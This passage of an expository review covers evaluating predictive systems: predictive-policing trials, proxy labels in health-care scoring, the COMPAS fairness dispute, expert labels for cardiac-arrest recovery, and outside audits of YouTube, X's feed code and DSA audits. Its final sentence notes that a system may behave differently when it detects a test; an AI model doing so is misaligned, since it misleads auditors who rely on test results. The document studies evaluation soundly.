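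The 31% figure is also very uncertain. In the five control districts, the areas under study had only 68 property crimes in three months, with between 8 and 22 in each district. A 31% reduction would be about four crimes per district, which is less than the ordinary variation between districts. The violent-crime phase had 24 crimes in the equivalent areas.

A rough calculation shows how far such trials fall short. Suppose crimes occur independently and the two groups are otherwise identical. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 30% reduction at the usual significance level, a trial needs about 150 crimes in the control group. To detect a 10% reduction, it needs about 1,500. These numbers are hard to reach because predictive policing is sold on its precision, and smaller boxes and shorter shifts leave fewer crimes to prevent. *Was the pope to blame?*, a later paper on the Philadelphia trial,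 considers four changes to the trial's design and finds that only larger patrol areas, with more crime in each, would help much.

### Plainfield's 23,631 unpatrolled forecasts

If police buy the software but ignore it, an evaluator can judge its forecasts without the effects of patrols sent in response to them. The Markup found that this happened with Geolitica's software in Plainfield, New Jersey. Between February and December 2018, the software made 23,760 forecasts for the city, each for a type of crime in a particular box on the map during a particular shift. Officers entered the box during the shift in only 129 cases, and the department said even those were coincidences.

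Of the remaining 23,631 forecasts, under 0.5% matched a reported crime. The rate was 0.6% for robbery and aggravated assault and 0.1% for burglary. The journalists concluded that the software did only slightly better than "blindly throwing darts at a map", even though they had enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses, which made matches more likely.

The low rate is weaker evidence against the software than it seems. Plainfield had 139 reported robberies and aggravated assaults in that period, while the software made 5,722 forecasts of these crimes for boxes that went unpatrolled. If each crime could match only one forecast, even a perfect system would have been right 2.4% of the time. The ceiling is a little higher because some forecasts overlapped. Precision was bound to be low because the software had to list 80 boxes a day in a city where such crimes were reported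 about every other day.

We can roughly estimate how well randomly placed forecasts would have done. Plainfield covers about six square miles, and each forecast lasted nearly 12 hours. If crimes were spread evenly over the city and the day, a random forecast would match a robbery or aggravated assault about 0.05% of the time. The software's forecasts matched 0.6% of the time, about ten times as often. For burglary, the software was perhaps two or three times better than chance.

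Police don't choose patrol areas at random, so the software should also be compared with simple alternatives. In the Kent trial, a map of the past week's crimes did far better than chance and not much worse than the human analysts. Nobody has published the same comparison for Plainfield, so the software may have done better or worse than a free map. Recall, the share of reported crimes that the forecasts anticipated, is also more informative than precision here. It was 10% (34 of the 336 reported crimes of the types covered), so officers who followed every forecast would have been in the wrong place for the other 90%.

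The Markup could count only reported crimes, so some predictions that looked wrong may have been right about crimes that nobody reported. If victims reported 41% of robberies and assaults, the share a national survey found for violent crime, and the software predicted the unreported ones equally well, its hit rate for those crimes would rise from 0.6% to about 1.4%.

### Avon and Somerset's scores for people

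The largest set of performance records to become public concerns Avon and Somerset Police, a British force that mainly scored people. Wilding and Burgess reported in June 2026, in *Police built a sprawling crime-prediction machine. Some results couldn’t be trusted*, that the force had built at least 23 models. Some estimated who would commit burglary, go missing or suffer domestic abuse. Others used a database that the force shared with Bristol City Council. It held records, including police intelligence, housing status and mental health, on close to half a million people.

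The journalists used records requests to obtain more than 36,000 performance scores for 13 models, covering 2017 to 2024. Eticas, a firm that audits algorithms, reviewed the scores and found that most of the models had low precision. Some scores also changed sharply over time, which Eticas considered unusual for well-managed models in use. A model for predicting burglars had a precision below 10% for more than three years, meaning that more than nine in ten of its flags were false alarms.

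The force says that it never deployed the burglary model and that an automated audit kept scoring an old file nobody had deleted. If so, the scores are weak evidence of how the model would have performed with fresh data, and the false alarms affected nobody. But an outsider reading the records could not have known whether the model was in use.

A precision of 10% also has to be compared with the base rate. If one person in 1,000 commits a burglary during the period, a list on which one in ten does so is 100 times as precise as a list chosen at random. But it is still wrong nine times out of ten, which might be acceptable for deciding whom to offer help finding work, but not for deciding whose home to search.

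Two other models, which estimated children's risk of sexual or criminal exploitation, are more troubling because council staff did have access to their scores. The charity Barnardo's provided anonymised data on 1,000 children known to have been sexually abused, and the first model looked for children with similar characteristics. It also used school absence, social-care needs and other facts from public agencies. Gary Davies, who headed the joint council and police team, recalls that social workers already knew most of the children with the highest scores. A model can have high precision on such cases and still be of little use, because it identifies children who are already receiving attention from social workers.

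Then the police decided to cover their whole area, which includes five councils. They couldn't reach data-sharing agreements with the other councils, so they stopped using Bristol's data and relied on police records alone. Staff noticed that vulnerable children were missing from the results. One complained that recent victims of sexual offences scored below people who had committed burglaries. Any test of the earlier version no longer applied, because the model now used different data.

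By June 2023, the council had stopped using both models, which staff had called "not fit for operational use". Social Finance, a non-profit organisation the council had hired to review the project, wanted to test them but could not find the source code or a list of the variables. Neither the council nor the police appears to have kept a record of the decision to stop. Davies says the scores did little harm because his staff never relied on them. Debbie Watson, a professor who has studied the project, believes the use of the scores seriously affected some young people. There is no good way to settle this disagreement without the code, the old scores and a record of what staff did with them.

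The force still uses a model in its Offender Management App, a system designed to hold data on about 300,000 people. According to its latest audit figures, from July 2025, the model identifies one in three of the people who go on to offend (a recall of about 33%), and three in four of the people it flags do offend (a precision of about 75%). If 3,000 people offended, the model would have flagged 1,000 of them and missed 2,000. It would also have flagged about 333 people who did not offend.

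These figures look much better than those for the burglary model, but they are hard to interpret. Police can only count offences that they have linked to a person, so recorded offending is a proxy label for actual offending. A flagged man who steals without getting caught counts as a false alarm. The model's apparent precision rises if officers watch flagged people more closely and so catch more of them, and falls if a warning persuades a flagged person to stop offending. The figures also include no comparison with a simple rule, such as flagging everyone the police arrested in the past six months.

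The force checked for racial bias with an app that compared average scores for white people and people of colour, and found no significant difference. Eticas objected that this comparison does not test whether the results are discriminatory. Two groups can have the same average score even if the model wrongly flags far more people in one of them.

### What police would need to record

The British government has put £75 million into PoliceAI, a new body that will help the 43 police forces of England and Wales adopt AI tools. Those forces could avoid many of these problems by planning the evaluation before switching a system on.

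Police departments should first log where officers went, when and for how long, and whether an officer or a resident first noticed each crime. Philadelphia's police cars had no location trackers, so researchers rode along on about 100 shifts to see what officers did. The Markup had forecasts for 38 American jurisdictions, but only Plainfield supplied enough patrol records to test the forecasts' accuracy. Even there, the crime reports didn't show who had noticed the crime.

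Forces also need a comparison group. Suppose the software flags 200 boxes per shift, and the force sends patrols to a random 100 of them. Residents report 12 crimes per 1,000 box-shifts in the boxes without patrols and 9 in the boxes with them, where officers also uncover another 5. The first figure shows how accurate the forecasts are when patrols don't interfere, and the force can compare it with the figure for boxes chosen from a simple crime map. The fall from 12 to 9 is an estimate of how much crime the patrols deter, and the 5 are crimes that might otherwise have gone unrecorded. At one shift a day, the force would need about six months to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall. Few forces have enough officers to cover every flagged box anyway, which makes it easier to justify leaving half of them without extra patrols.

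Residents' reports are still an imperfect measure, because people may call the police more readily when they see a patrol car nearby. A better evaluation would also use outcomes that police activity does not create, such as hospital treatment for assault injuries, insurance claims for stolen cars or surveys that ask people whether they have been victims of crime. Surveys also capture crimes that nobody reported. Bogotá's survey reached about 530 people per district, of whom perhaps 60 had been victims, which is enough to reveal a large difference between districts but not to measure crime on a single block. A force that wants to evaluate forecasts for individual blocks will still have to rely mostly on its own records.

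## Proxies, expert judgement and disputes over the right answer

People who disagree about whether an AI recommendation was right may be having one of three disputes. They may think the label doesn't measure what matters, as when a hospital records what patients cost but wants to know how ill they are. More complete data wouldn't settle this kind of dispute, because even with complete police records, people would still argue over whether arrests are the right thing to count. They may agree on the question but disagree about the case, as when two neurologists study the same brain scan and only one thinks the patient could wake up. Or they may agree on every fact but want different things from the system, as when a court wants a high-risk label to mean the same for everybody and defendants want false alarms to be equally likely for everybody.

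A second measure can reveal a bad proxy, and a panel of experts can show how uncertain a case is, but neither can determine which mistakes a court should care about most.

### When spending stands in for illness

American health systems offer patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. Many use software to choose these patients, and such tools score about 200 million Americans a year. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a widely used tool at a large academic hospital in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*. The tool predicted how much each patient's care would cost over the next year. The hospital automatically selected patients with the top 3% of scores for its programme, and asked doctors to consider others who scored above the 55th percentile.

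The researchers had records on 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 white patients. The software did not use race, and its cost predictions were about equally good for both groups. Among patients with the top 5% of scores, care later cost an average of $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for white patients. But at the cutoff for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Black patients also had worse blood pressure, diabetes and anaemia than white patients with the same score.

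The reason is that care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Possible explanations include difficulty getting to appointments, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. A model that predicted spending accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were. An evaluator who tested the software against spending would have found little wrong with it. The Society of Actuaries had used that test to compare the ten most widely used programs.

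Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, changing only the label.

| What the model learned to predict | Black share of the top 3% | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

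Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, an article from one researcher's university, cites a larger increase, from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and white patients at the cutoff were equally ill. None of the retrained models produced a share close to 46.5%.

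The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than white patients with the same scores. A new label that combined health with cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

The number of chronic conditions is also a proxy, because records include only the illnesses that doctors have found. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) notes that poor care and barriers to access lead to underdiagnosis. If underdiagnosis is more common among Black patients, the true gap in health is even larger than the one the researchers measured. Neither label measures how much a patient would benefit from the programme. A hospital that mainly wants to save money has a better reason to predict cost, but avoidable cost still seems a more sensible label, because these programmes work mainly by preventing emergencies.

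### Testing what a score measures

Construct validity is the degree to which a system predicts what its users intend it to predict. Evaluators can test it by checking whether a score agrees with other measures of the same thing, as the researchers did with blood pressure and diabetes. They can also test discriminant validity by checking whether the score is measuring something else. For example, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions used a model to find fraudulent benefit claims, but its label included any inaccurate claim, so honest mistakes counted as fraud.

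Coston (2026) turns this check into a statistical test in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms*. The evaluator chooses one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable but imperfect stand-ins for the real target, and an impermissible outcome that the score should not track. The evaluator then uses separate data to convert the score into a probability of each outcome and compares the errors for each person. The system passes only if its predictions are reliably worse for the impermissible outcome. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may be too small.

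Coston tried the test on a model that used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict which law students would earn above-median first-year grades. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed the test for gender but not for race. A second model, which Coston had trained to hide students' race, also failed for race, although its scores were less correlated with race (0.10) than with any permissible outcome (0.14 to 0.21).

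The failures on race may reflect the data more than the models, because 93% of the students were white. Giving every student a 93% chance of being white would produce an average squared error of only 0.065, compared with 0.25 for giving every student a 50% chance of above-median grades. A score with no information about race would therefore fail the test too, even if it were converted into separate probabilities. The simple correlations are more worrying for the first model, whose scores were more closely related to race (0.39) than to any measure of success (0.22 to 0.29).

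Passing the test is also limited evidence, because the permissible outcomes may have the same flaw. In the health-care case, total cost and avoidable cost both depend partly on how easily a patient can get care.

### COMPAS and two kinds of equal treatment

COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica accused it of racial discrimination, showing that it made different kinds of mistakes for different races. Among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than white ones to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that its ratings were calibrated, meaning that people with the same rating reoffended about equally often whatever their race. This account of the dispute comes from Loftus and colleagues and is reprinted in Stoyanovich and Wood's university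 course reader, *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

Both claims can be true. Suppose a score is used on two groups of 1,000 people each, and half of group A but a fifth of group B will reoffend.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Will reoffend, flagged | 300 | 120 |
| Will not reoffend, flagged | 200 | 80 |
| Precision | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
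| Recall | 300/500 = 60% | 120/200 = 60% |
| False positive rate | 200/500 = 40% | 80/800 = 10% |

In both groups, 60% of the people flagged reoffend, and 60% of the people who reoffend are flagged. But people in group A who do not reoffend are four times as likely to be flagged as people in group B who do not reoffend.

To see why, write p for the base rate, the share of a group that will reoffend. Correct flags make up p × recall of the group. For every correct flag there are (1 − precision)/precision false ones. Dividing the false flags by the share who will not reoffend, 1 − p, gives

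false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall.

If precision and recall are the same in both groups, only p/(1 − p) differs. It is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B, so group A's false positive rate must be four times group B's. A better score narrows the gap between the rates but doesn't change their ratio. With precision and recall both at 90%, the rates would be 10% and 2.5%. According to Loftus and colleagues, Jon Kleinberg's team and Alexandra Chouldechova proved more generally that when base rates differ, a score cannot have both equal error rates and equal calibration, except in special cases such as perfect prediction.

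The proof doesn't show that COMPAS is a good score. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS, which ranked a person who went on to fail above one who did not between 64% and 73% of the time. They also note that very few validation studies report calibration, the property Northpointe based its defence on.

ProPublica's best argument is that someone can lose his freedom because of a false alarm. A man in group A who would never have reoffended gains nothing from knowing that flags are equally reliable in both groups. The base rates may also be wrong, since police may arrest people in one group more readily for the same behaviour. Loftus and colleagues point out that both standards use the recorded outcomes as if they were accurate, so a score can meet either one and still preserve a bias in the records.

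Northpointe's best argument is that a judge doesn't know who will reoffend, so she has to act on the risk of the person in front of her. Suppose the score instead had a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of 20% in both groups. Then 75% of the people flagged in group A would reoffend (300 of 400), but only 43% of those flagged in group B (120 of 280). If the judge treated all flags alike, she would jail people in group B on much weaker grounds.

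More data can't settle which of these is worse. The answer may also depend on what happens to people who are flagged. False alarms do great harm if the court jails those people, but almost no harm if it texts them about their court dates. In that case, it matters more whether the score misses people who need a reminder. In the health-care programme, a high score brought help, so the injustice was to the sick patients the software missed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly call the cutoff for "high risk" a normative choice rather than an empirical one.

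### Asking experts what would have happened

Both sides of the COMPAS dispute could see whether released defendants were arrested again. But when the comatose cardiac-arrest patients described earlier died after doctors stopped or limited treatment, nobody could know whether they would otherwise have recovered. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked 38 international experts to estimate these patients' chances. Groups of three or four met by video to review each case, including the original brain scans and recordings of brain activity, and could ask for more information. Each expert then independently rated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if treatment had continued, using seven categories from zero to above 50%. The panel spent 1,032 expert-hours on 1,431 patients.

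The researchers focused mainly on a threshold of 1%, which doctors in an earlier survey had considered important. All the experts put the chance at or below 1% for 518 patients (36%), and all put it above 1% for 227 (16%). They disagreed about the other 686 (48%). So 64% of the patients had a meaningful chance according to at least one expert. This share depends heavily on the threshold, and falls to 14% when the threshold is 10%.

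Two checks suggest that the experts were not guessing. When they saw 34 cases again at least a year later, their typical answer did not change. They also assessed 30 patients who had recovered, without being told the outcome, and no expert gave any of them a chance of recovery of 25% or less. This second check shows only that experts can recognise patients who will do well, not whether 1% of the patients they give a 1% chance would recover.

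Shen and colleagues used the panel's estimates to evaluate prediction models. They measured the squared error of the predicted probabilities for patients with known outcomes, and the average distance between the predictions and the experts' mean estimate for the others. XGBoost, which appears in the table, is a common method that combines many decision trees.

| Model | Squared error, known outcomes | Distance from experts, percentage points |
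|---|---|---|
| Neural network trained on known outcomes | 0.116 | 41.0 |
| XGBoost trained on known outcomes | 0.120 | 40.5 |
| XGBoost trained on known outcomes and expert averages | 0.173 | 16.4 |
| Neural network adjusted moderately towards the experts | 0.230 | 12.2 |
| Neural network adjusted strongly towards the experts | 0.407 | 5.3 |

The two measures rank the five models in exactly opposite orders. However, the last two models, despite their agreement with the experts, predict outcomes poorly. About 68% of the patients with known outcomes recovered, so predicting a 68% chance of recovery for every one of them would give a squared error of 0.218, lower than either model's. The researchers present the choice as a trade-off and do not name a best model.

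More fundamentally, the experts may share the beliefs that led doctors to stop treatment. Doctors learn to judge which patients are hopeless partly by seeing patients die after treatment ends, and those deaths seem to confirm the original judgement. The panel members had trained in the same way and knew these patients had died. Those who worked at the hospital that treated the patients were slightly more pessimistic than the rest, though they may also have understood the cases better.

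Shen and colleagues' results show that this problem would be hard to detect by comparing models with experts. They trained one XGBoost model as if none of the patients with unknown outcomes would have recovered. It came closer to the experts (14.0 points) than the model trained on the experts' averages (16.4 points). Two other types of model showed the same pattern. Most expert estimates were close to zero, so a model can agree closely with them just by predicting low chances of recovery, even if it has only learned when doctors tend to give up.

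Recruiting more experts with the same training would make the average more precise but would not correct a mistake they share. Evidence from places where law or custom discourages doctors from withdrawing treatment would be more informative, although doctors there may still give less intensive treatment to patients they expect to die.

Waiting longer would also help. In Elmer and colleagues' data, a quarter of the withdrawals of life support for poor neurological prognosis took place within 37 hours of the cardiac arrest, while a quarter of the patients who recovered took more than 91 hours to wake up. According to *The neurological phoenix*, a review of the 2025 European guidelines, doctors should now wait at least 72 hours and have at least two signs that agree before predicting a poor outcome, and should observe patients for longer if the signs are unclear. Hospitals that follow this advice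 will learn the true outcomes of some patients who would previously have died before they had time to wake up.

### When competent raters disagree

Even if the experts share no bias, an evaluator must decide what to do when they disagree. *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Elmer, 2025) compared ten ways to label patients from the same hospital. The resulting models ranked patients with known outcomes almost equally well (0.921 to 0.927, where 0.5 is guessing). But among patients who died after treatment was stopped, the number given a 1% or lower chance of recovery varied greatly from model to model. Doctors often consider stopping treatment at that level.

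| How the model learned from patients with unknown outcomes | Share given a chance of 1% or less |
|---|---|
| Assume that none would have recovered | 52.0% |
| Leave them out | 30.1% |
| Use experts' estimates only where they agreed about the 1% threshold | 10.9% |
| Use the average estimate | 6.9% |
| Use every estimate separately | 6.7% |
| Use the most optimistic estimate | 0.6% |

For 323 patients, about one in five, at least one of the ten models predicted a chance of 1% or less and another predicted more than 10%. The known outcomes did not show which was right.

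Training on every estimate gave almost the same result as training on the average, because a model trained on conflicting answers tends to learn their average. Keeping the full spread of ratings is more useful when scoring a system. Suppose ten people, two of whom belong to a religious minority, rate 100 online posts that joke about that minority. For every post, six of the eight outsiders say it is acceptable, while the other two outsiders and both minority members find it offensive. A moderation system approves all 100 posts.

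| Method of scoring | Result for the system |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Right on 100% of posts |
| Full spread of ratings | Agrees with 60% of ratings |
| Results by group | Agrees with 75% of outsiders' ratings and 0% of the minority's |

Majority voting works well if people know the right answer but sometimes click the wrong button, since the mistakes tend to cancel out. If they disagree about what counts as offensive, the vote makes the larger group's opinion the ground truth. In the cardiac-arrest study, majority voting would have settled many of the 686 disputed cases by two votes to one and left no record of the dissent.

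The full spread of ratings preserves that information, and it lets an evaluator credit a system that estimates a 40% chance that a reader will be offended. But the platform must still either show the post or remove it. Reporting results by group shows whose judgement the system follows, but evaluators must then decide which groups to compare and how many raters each needs, since two people can't represent a whole religion. Elmer and colleagues made such a comparison between experts at the treating hospital and experts elsewhere. They also warn that if experts hold fundamentally different views, the average of those views may be meaningless.

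The same difficulty arises when developers use a language model to rate another system's answers, which is much cheaper than paying people to rate them. Developers usually check the model by measuring how often it agrees with human raters. If several ratings are acceptable but the human raters must choose one, this check can favour the worse model.

Suppose doctors rate 100 replies from a medical chatbot as safe or unsafe. Of these, 45 are clearly safe, 15 are clearly unsafe, and 40 could reasonably be called either. The doctors must choose one rating for each reply, and they call all 40 unclear replies safe. Two language models then rate the same replies. Model A rates all the clear cases correctly but calls the unclear ones unsafe, so it agrees with the doctors 60% of the time. Model B calls everything safe and agrees 85% of the time, although it misses every clearly unsafe reply. If the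 doctors could mark every rating they found acceptable, A would score 100% and B would still score 85%.

If doctors marked both answers to avoid a hard decision, this method would make every model look good. Using several language models instead of one may not help much. If they were trained on similar text, they may make the same mistakes, just as doctors with the same training may be pessimistic about the same patients.

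### Should anyone use a prediction without a valid label?

Some researchers conclude that certain predictive systems should not be used at all. Liu and colleagues cite work by Wang and colleagues that challenges the legitimacy of using predictions to make important decisions about people. With the cardiac-arrest models, for example, a developer could choose any of the ten labelling methods, defend it and report an excellent accuracy figure, yet the choice could affect whether a patient lives. Schoeffer and colleagues argue that better statistical methods will not solve this problem, because each method depends on assumptions that nobody can check or that are known to be false. Coston advises developers whose models repeatedly fail a validity test to ask whether the task is suitable for prediction, instead of adjusting the model until it passes.

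The usual reply is that people would otherwise make these decisions using the same poor measures. Liu and colleagues discuss the "bureaucratic counterfactual", meaning what an organisation would do without a model. For housing vouchers, the alternative is often a list of priority categories that mixes ideas about who deserves help, ties to the local area and health needs, with no clearly defined outcome. The doctors who withdrew treatment from comatose patients had information the models lacked, such as what families told them and some medical details. But like the models' developers, they never learned whether those patients would have recovered.

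Human review may not correct a bad label either. In the health-care study, 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random among those with the same scores, the share would have been 18.3%, so the doctors' judgement made little difference. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

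This reply justifies comparing a model with the existing process, but it doesn't make the model's label valid. Software can also spread one mistake across a whole country, whereas individual doctors may err in different directions. A family can also ask a doctor to explain her reasons. But a mistake in software can be easier to find and fix. The health-care manufacturer removed most of the measured bias by changing one label, whereas changing the habits of thousands of doctors would be much harder.

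The case against prediction is strongest when no better label is available, the decision is irreversible, and acting on the prediction destroys the evidence that could prove it wrong. All three are true of a model that recommends ending life support. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest predicting something else that would still help doctors but whose true value can be determined. A hospital could, for instance, use software to identify patients whose doctors should wait a few more days before deciding, then count how many of them wake up.

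## Audits by outsiders

A hospital holds its patients' records, so it can count how many of them wake up. A patient, journalist or researcher who doubts the hospital's software doesn't have those records and needs an outside audit, which is an assessment by someone other than the system's maker or deployer. The information an auditor can see largely determines what the audit can establish.

| What the auditor sees | What the audit can establish | Typical error |
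|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Whether changing one input changes the result | Testing cases unlike the real ones |
| Test accounts | What the system shows an account with a known history | Treating scripted behaviour as human behaviour |
| Data donated by users | What some real people saw | Treating donors as typical users |
| Public records | What a public body measured and kept | Misreading records that lack context |
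| Released code | Which mechanisms exist | Assuming that published code is running |
| Full inside access | How the company built and manages the system | Checking paperwork instead of behaviour |

Anyone can test a public website, but a company that gives an auditor full inside access usually also chooses and pays that auditor, so auditors who know more about a system tend to be less independent.

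### Testing a system from the outside

An auditor who can see only a system's outputs might send an employer's screening software 1,000 pairs of CVs, each pair identical except for the applicant's name. Any consistent difference in the scores must come from the name. She will not learn why the software treats names differently, or how many real applicants it affects, since their CVs may be very different from the test CVs.

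Social media feeds are harder to test because they depend on what an account has done before. Auditors therefore create test accounts, often called sock puppets, and program them to search, watch and click. Since the auditors know everything an account has done, they can easily catch some false statements by the platform. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) cites a study of accounts that had never posted a comment on TikTok. TikTok gave the explanation "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it showed them.

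It is hard to find out whether a recommender pushes people towards extreme content. A test account that always clicks on the top recommendation may end up watching partisan videos, but a person might have chosen equally partisan videos without any recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) addressed this problem in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* by comparing what programmed accounts watched with what real people watched.

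The researchers used browsing records from 87,988 Americans on a panel run by the research company Nielsen. From these they took 125 sequences of 120 YouTube videos, 32 from people who watched almost entirely centrist news and 93 from people who watched varying amounts of far-right news. For each sequence, four accounts watched the first 60 videos in the same order, so YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the remaining 60 videos in the sequence. The other three each chose their next 60 by a different fixed rule: the top video in the sidebar, a random video from the sidebar, or a random video from the homepage.

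On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those watched by the account that copied the person. The difference was small for centrists but grew with the number of far-right videos in the first half. Thirty more far-right videos widened the gap by roughly 0.06 to 0.09 points on a partisanship scale with a standard deviation of 0.08.

In a second experiment, accounts watched 30 far-right videos and then switched to videos from a centrist's viewing history. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after another 30 to 40 videos, but a few still appeared on the homepage after 90.

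Hosseinmardi and colleagues conclude that people's viewing mostly reflects their own preferences, and that the recommender has, if anything, a moderating effect. Their results are good evidence that YouTube in early 2023 did not draw viewers to the far right if they just followed its suggestions. They are weaker evidence that the recommendations did no harm, because people do not click at random. If 3 of the 30 videos in the sidebar are far-right, an account that picks randomly will watch one 10% of the time, but a viewer who wants such videos can pick one every time. The real viewing histories also included videos that YouTube had recommended, so the copied sequences do not show what people would have watched without a recommender.

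The accounts also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the panel covered only desktop computers. Even a slower test would differ from human use, because test accounts usually have no friends on the platform and keep watching when a person would have got bored. Solarova and colleagues call current scripts incomplete and inauthentic, partly because researchers write them by hand from intuition. Small choices, such as session length, can change the conclusion, and other researchers often struggle to reproduce it.

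### Data from real users

Auditors can avoid scripts by asking users to donate data. A user might download her viewing history and send it to the auditor, or install software that records what a platform shows her.

A viewing history shows what a person chose to watch but not what else the platform offered. Hosseinmardi and colleagues see this weakness in earlier studies of panel data. Those studies found that people's viewing of radical videos did not increase over time, on average, and closely matched what they read elsewhere on the web. These findings suggest people's tastes matter, but YouTube might still have been recommending more extreme videos that they ignored.

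A stronger design records the recommendations themselves, as Milli and colleagues did with Twitter users' algorithmic and chronological feeds. They compared the two feeds of each user, with the accounts that user really followed. Users could also say which tweets they wanted to see, which a test account cannot do.

Donors may differ from other users, though. They have to hear about the study, trust the researchers and be willing to reveal what they watch. Hosseinmardi and colleagues expect that heavy viewers of extreme content will rarely volunteer, and such viewers are few. Of the 48,026 Nielsen panellists who watched anything on YouTube, the researchers found only 90 who were heavy viewers of far-right content. At that rate, 1,000 donors would include about two such people, even if they were as willing to take part as everyone else. Giving those two more weight would not help much if the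 people who refused watch different things, just as approved borrowers can be a poor guide to refused applicants.

If the deployer is a public body, auditors can also request its records, as journalists did with Avon and Somerset Police. But the records may not show whether anyone used the system.

### Reading the code behind X's feed

Neither test accounts nor donated data can show why a system favours certain posts. Source code might, but auditors rarely get to see it. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) cite a review of 176 algorithm audits, only one of which had inspected source code. They were able to inspect X's recommender because the company published much of its code in 2023 and released a major update in September 2025.

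The release has about 615,000 lines, so Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and worked backwards:

1. They listed the components that X described as live or recently changed.
2. They began with the code that assembles the feed and followed its connections to each component.
3. They set aside code that the current system never reaches.
4. They traced every piece of information a component uses until they found its source or the trail left the release.
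5. They graded how far an outsider could inspect each component, and recorded each missing source as a dead end.

The third step prevented many false findings. The release still contains code from 2023 that the 2025 system doesn't use, including 36 references to settings the system no longer has. Without this step, the auditors would have counted those references as dead ends too.

The code reveals parts of X's recommendation system at four levels of detail. Some rules are fully visible, such as the one that drops posts more than 48 hours old before ranking. For others, the code shows the rule but not the setting X uses. By default, for example, a post loses a quarter of its score if the viewer doesn't follow its author, and a reply also loses a quarter. A reply from someone the viewer doesn't follow would keep 0.75 × 0.75 = 56% of its score, but X may have changed both numbers. At the third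 level, the code calls outside services whose workings are hidden, and at the fourth, it only mentions things by name.

Bekavac and Mayer found 13 dead ends in code that the current system reaches. Several involve Grok, X's large language model, which can label posts as spam, violent or low-quality.

| What the public code depends on | What X has not released |
|---|---|
| Main ranking model | The model, its input features and its learned weights |
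| Alternative ranking model | The model and the definitions of what it predicts |
| Scores for how well posts match a user's interests | The services that supply them, and whether they are on |
| Account reputation scores | The settings and data behind them |
| Grok's labels for posts | The prompts and the model |
| Definitions of those labels, including political leaning | The definitions |
| Grok's topic categories | The codes that identify them |
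| List of "evergreen" posts, which can get extra distribution | How X chooses them |
| Index of evergreen videos | How X fills it |
| Gold, grey and legacy verification badges | How X assigns them |
| Video carousel in the feed | All the code for the product behind it |
| 30 ranking weights | The values in use |
| Switches for Grok's labels and other features | Which ones are on |

The missing weights alone can prevent outsiders from working out which posts rank first. The main model predicts how likely a user is to like a post, reply to it and so on, and the system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results. In the public code, all 30 weights are set to zero. Suppose post A has a 10% chance of a like and a 0.2% chance of a reply, while post B has a 4% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a reply. X's documentation in 2023 reportedly gave a reply 27 times the weight of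 a like, which would rank post B first, by 0.31 to 0.15. If a reply counted only three times as much as a like, post A would rank first, by 0.11 to 0.07.

The audit found two mechanisms worth investigating. In March 2023, the code multiplied the scores of accounts with a blue checkmark, which users can buy, by 4 for their followers and by 2 for other people. The 2025 release no longer has that boost, but the ranking model still takes an author's checkmark status as an input. Paying could therefore still help a post, though the code doesn't show by how much. Grok can also label a post's political leaning. According to a comment in the code, this label doesn't affect recommendations. The released code is consistent with that, but Bekavac and Mayer couldn't check whether or how unreleased systems use the label.

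To close these gaps, Bekavac and Mayer ask for Grok's prompts, its accuracy on each label, the weights and switches in use, a list of the code that runs, and new releases whenever the live system changes. Auditors would also need stored copies of Grok's labels, because the model may label the same post differently a second time. Outsiders also can't confirm that published code is the code a company runs. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse the rewritten code that X published in January 2026, so their findings may not describe the current feed.

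### Audits that platforms pay for

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives some auditors much more access. Its strictest rules apply to a list of platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the European Commission added ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox to the list in August 2026. Under Article 37, each company on the list must hire an independent auditor at least once a year to check whether it complies with the law. The auditor can interview managers and inspect internal documents, settings and samples of code, and must recommend changes if its opinion is not positive.

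Solarova and colleagues studied the first audit reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, all from 2024. They found that the auditors had borrowed their methods from financial auditing, which mostly checks whether a company has the right procedures and follows them. This approach suits financial records better than a recommender that keeps learning from its users. A system may also behave differently when it can detect a test, so a good audit result may not reflect how it behaves in ordinary use.

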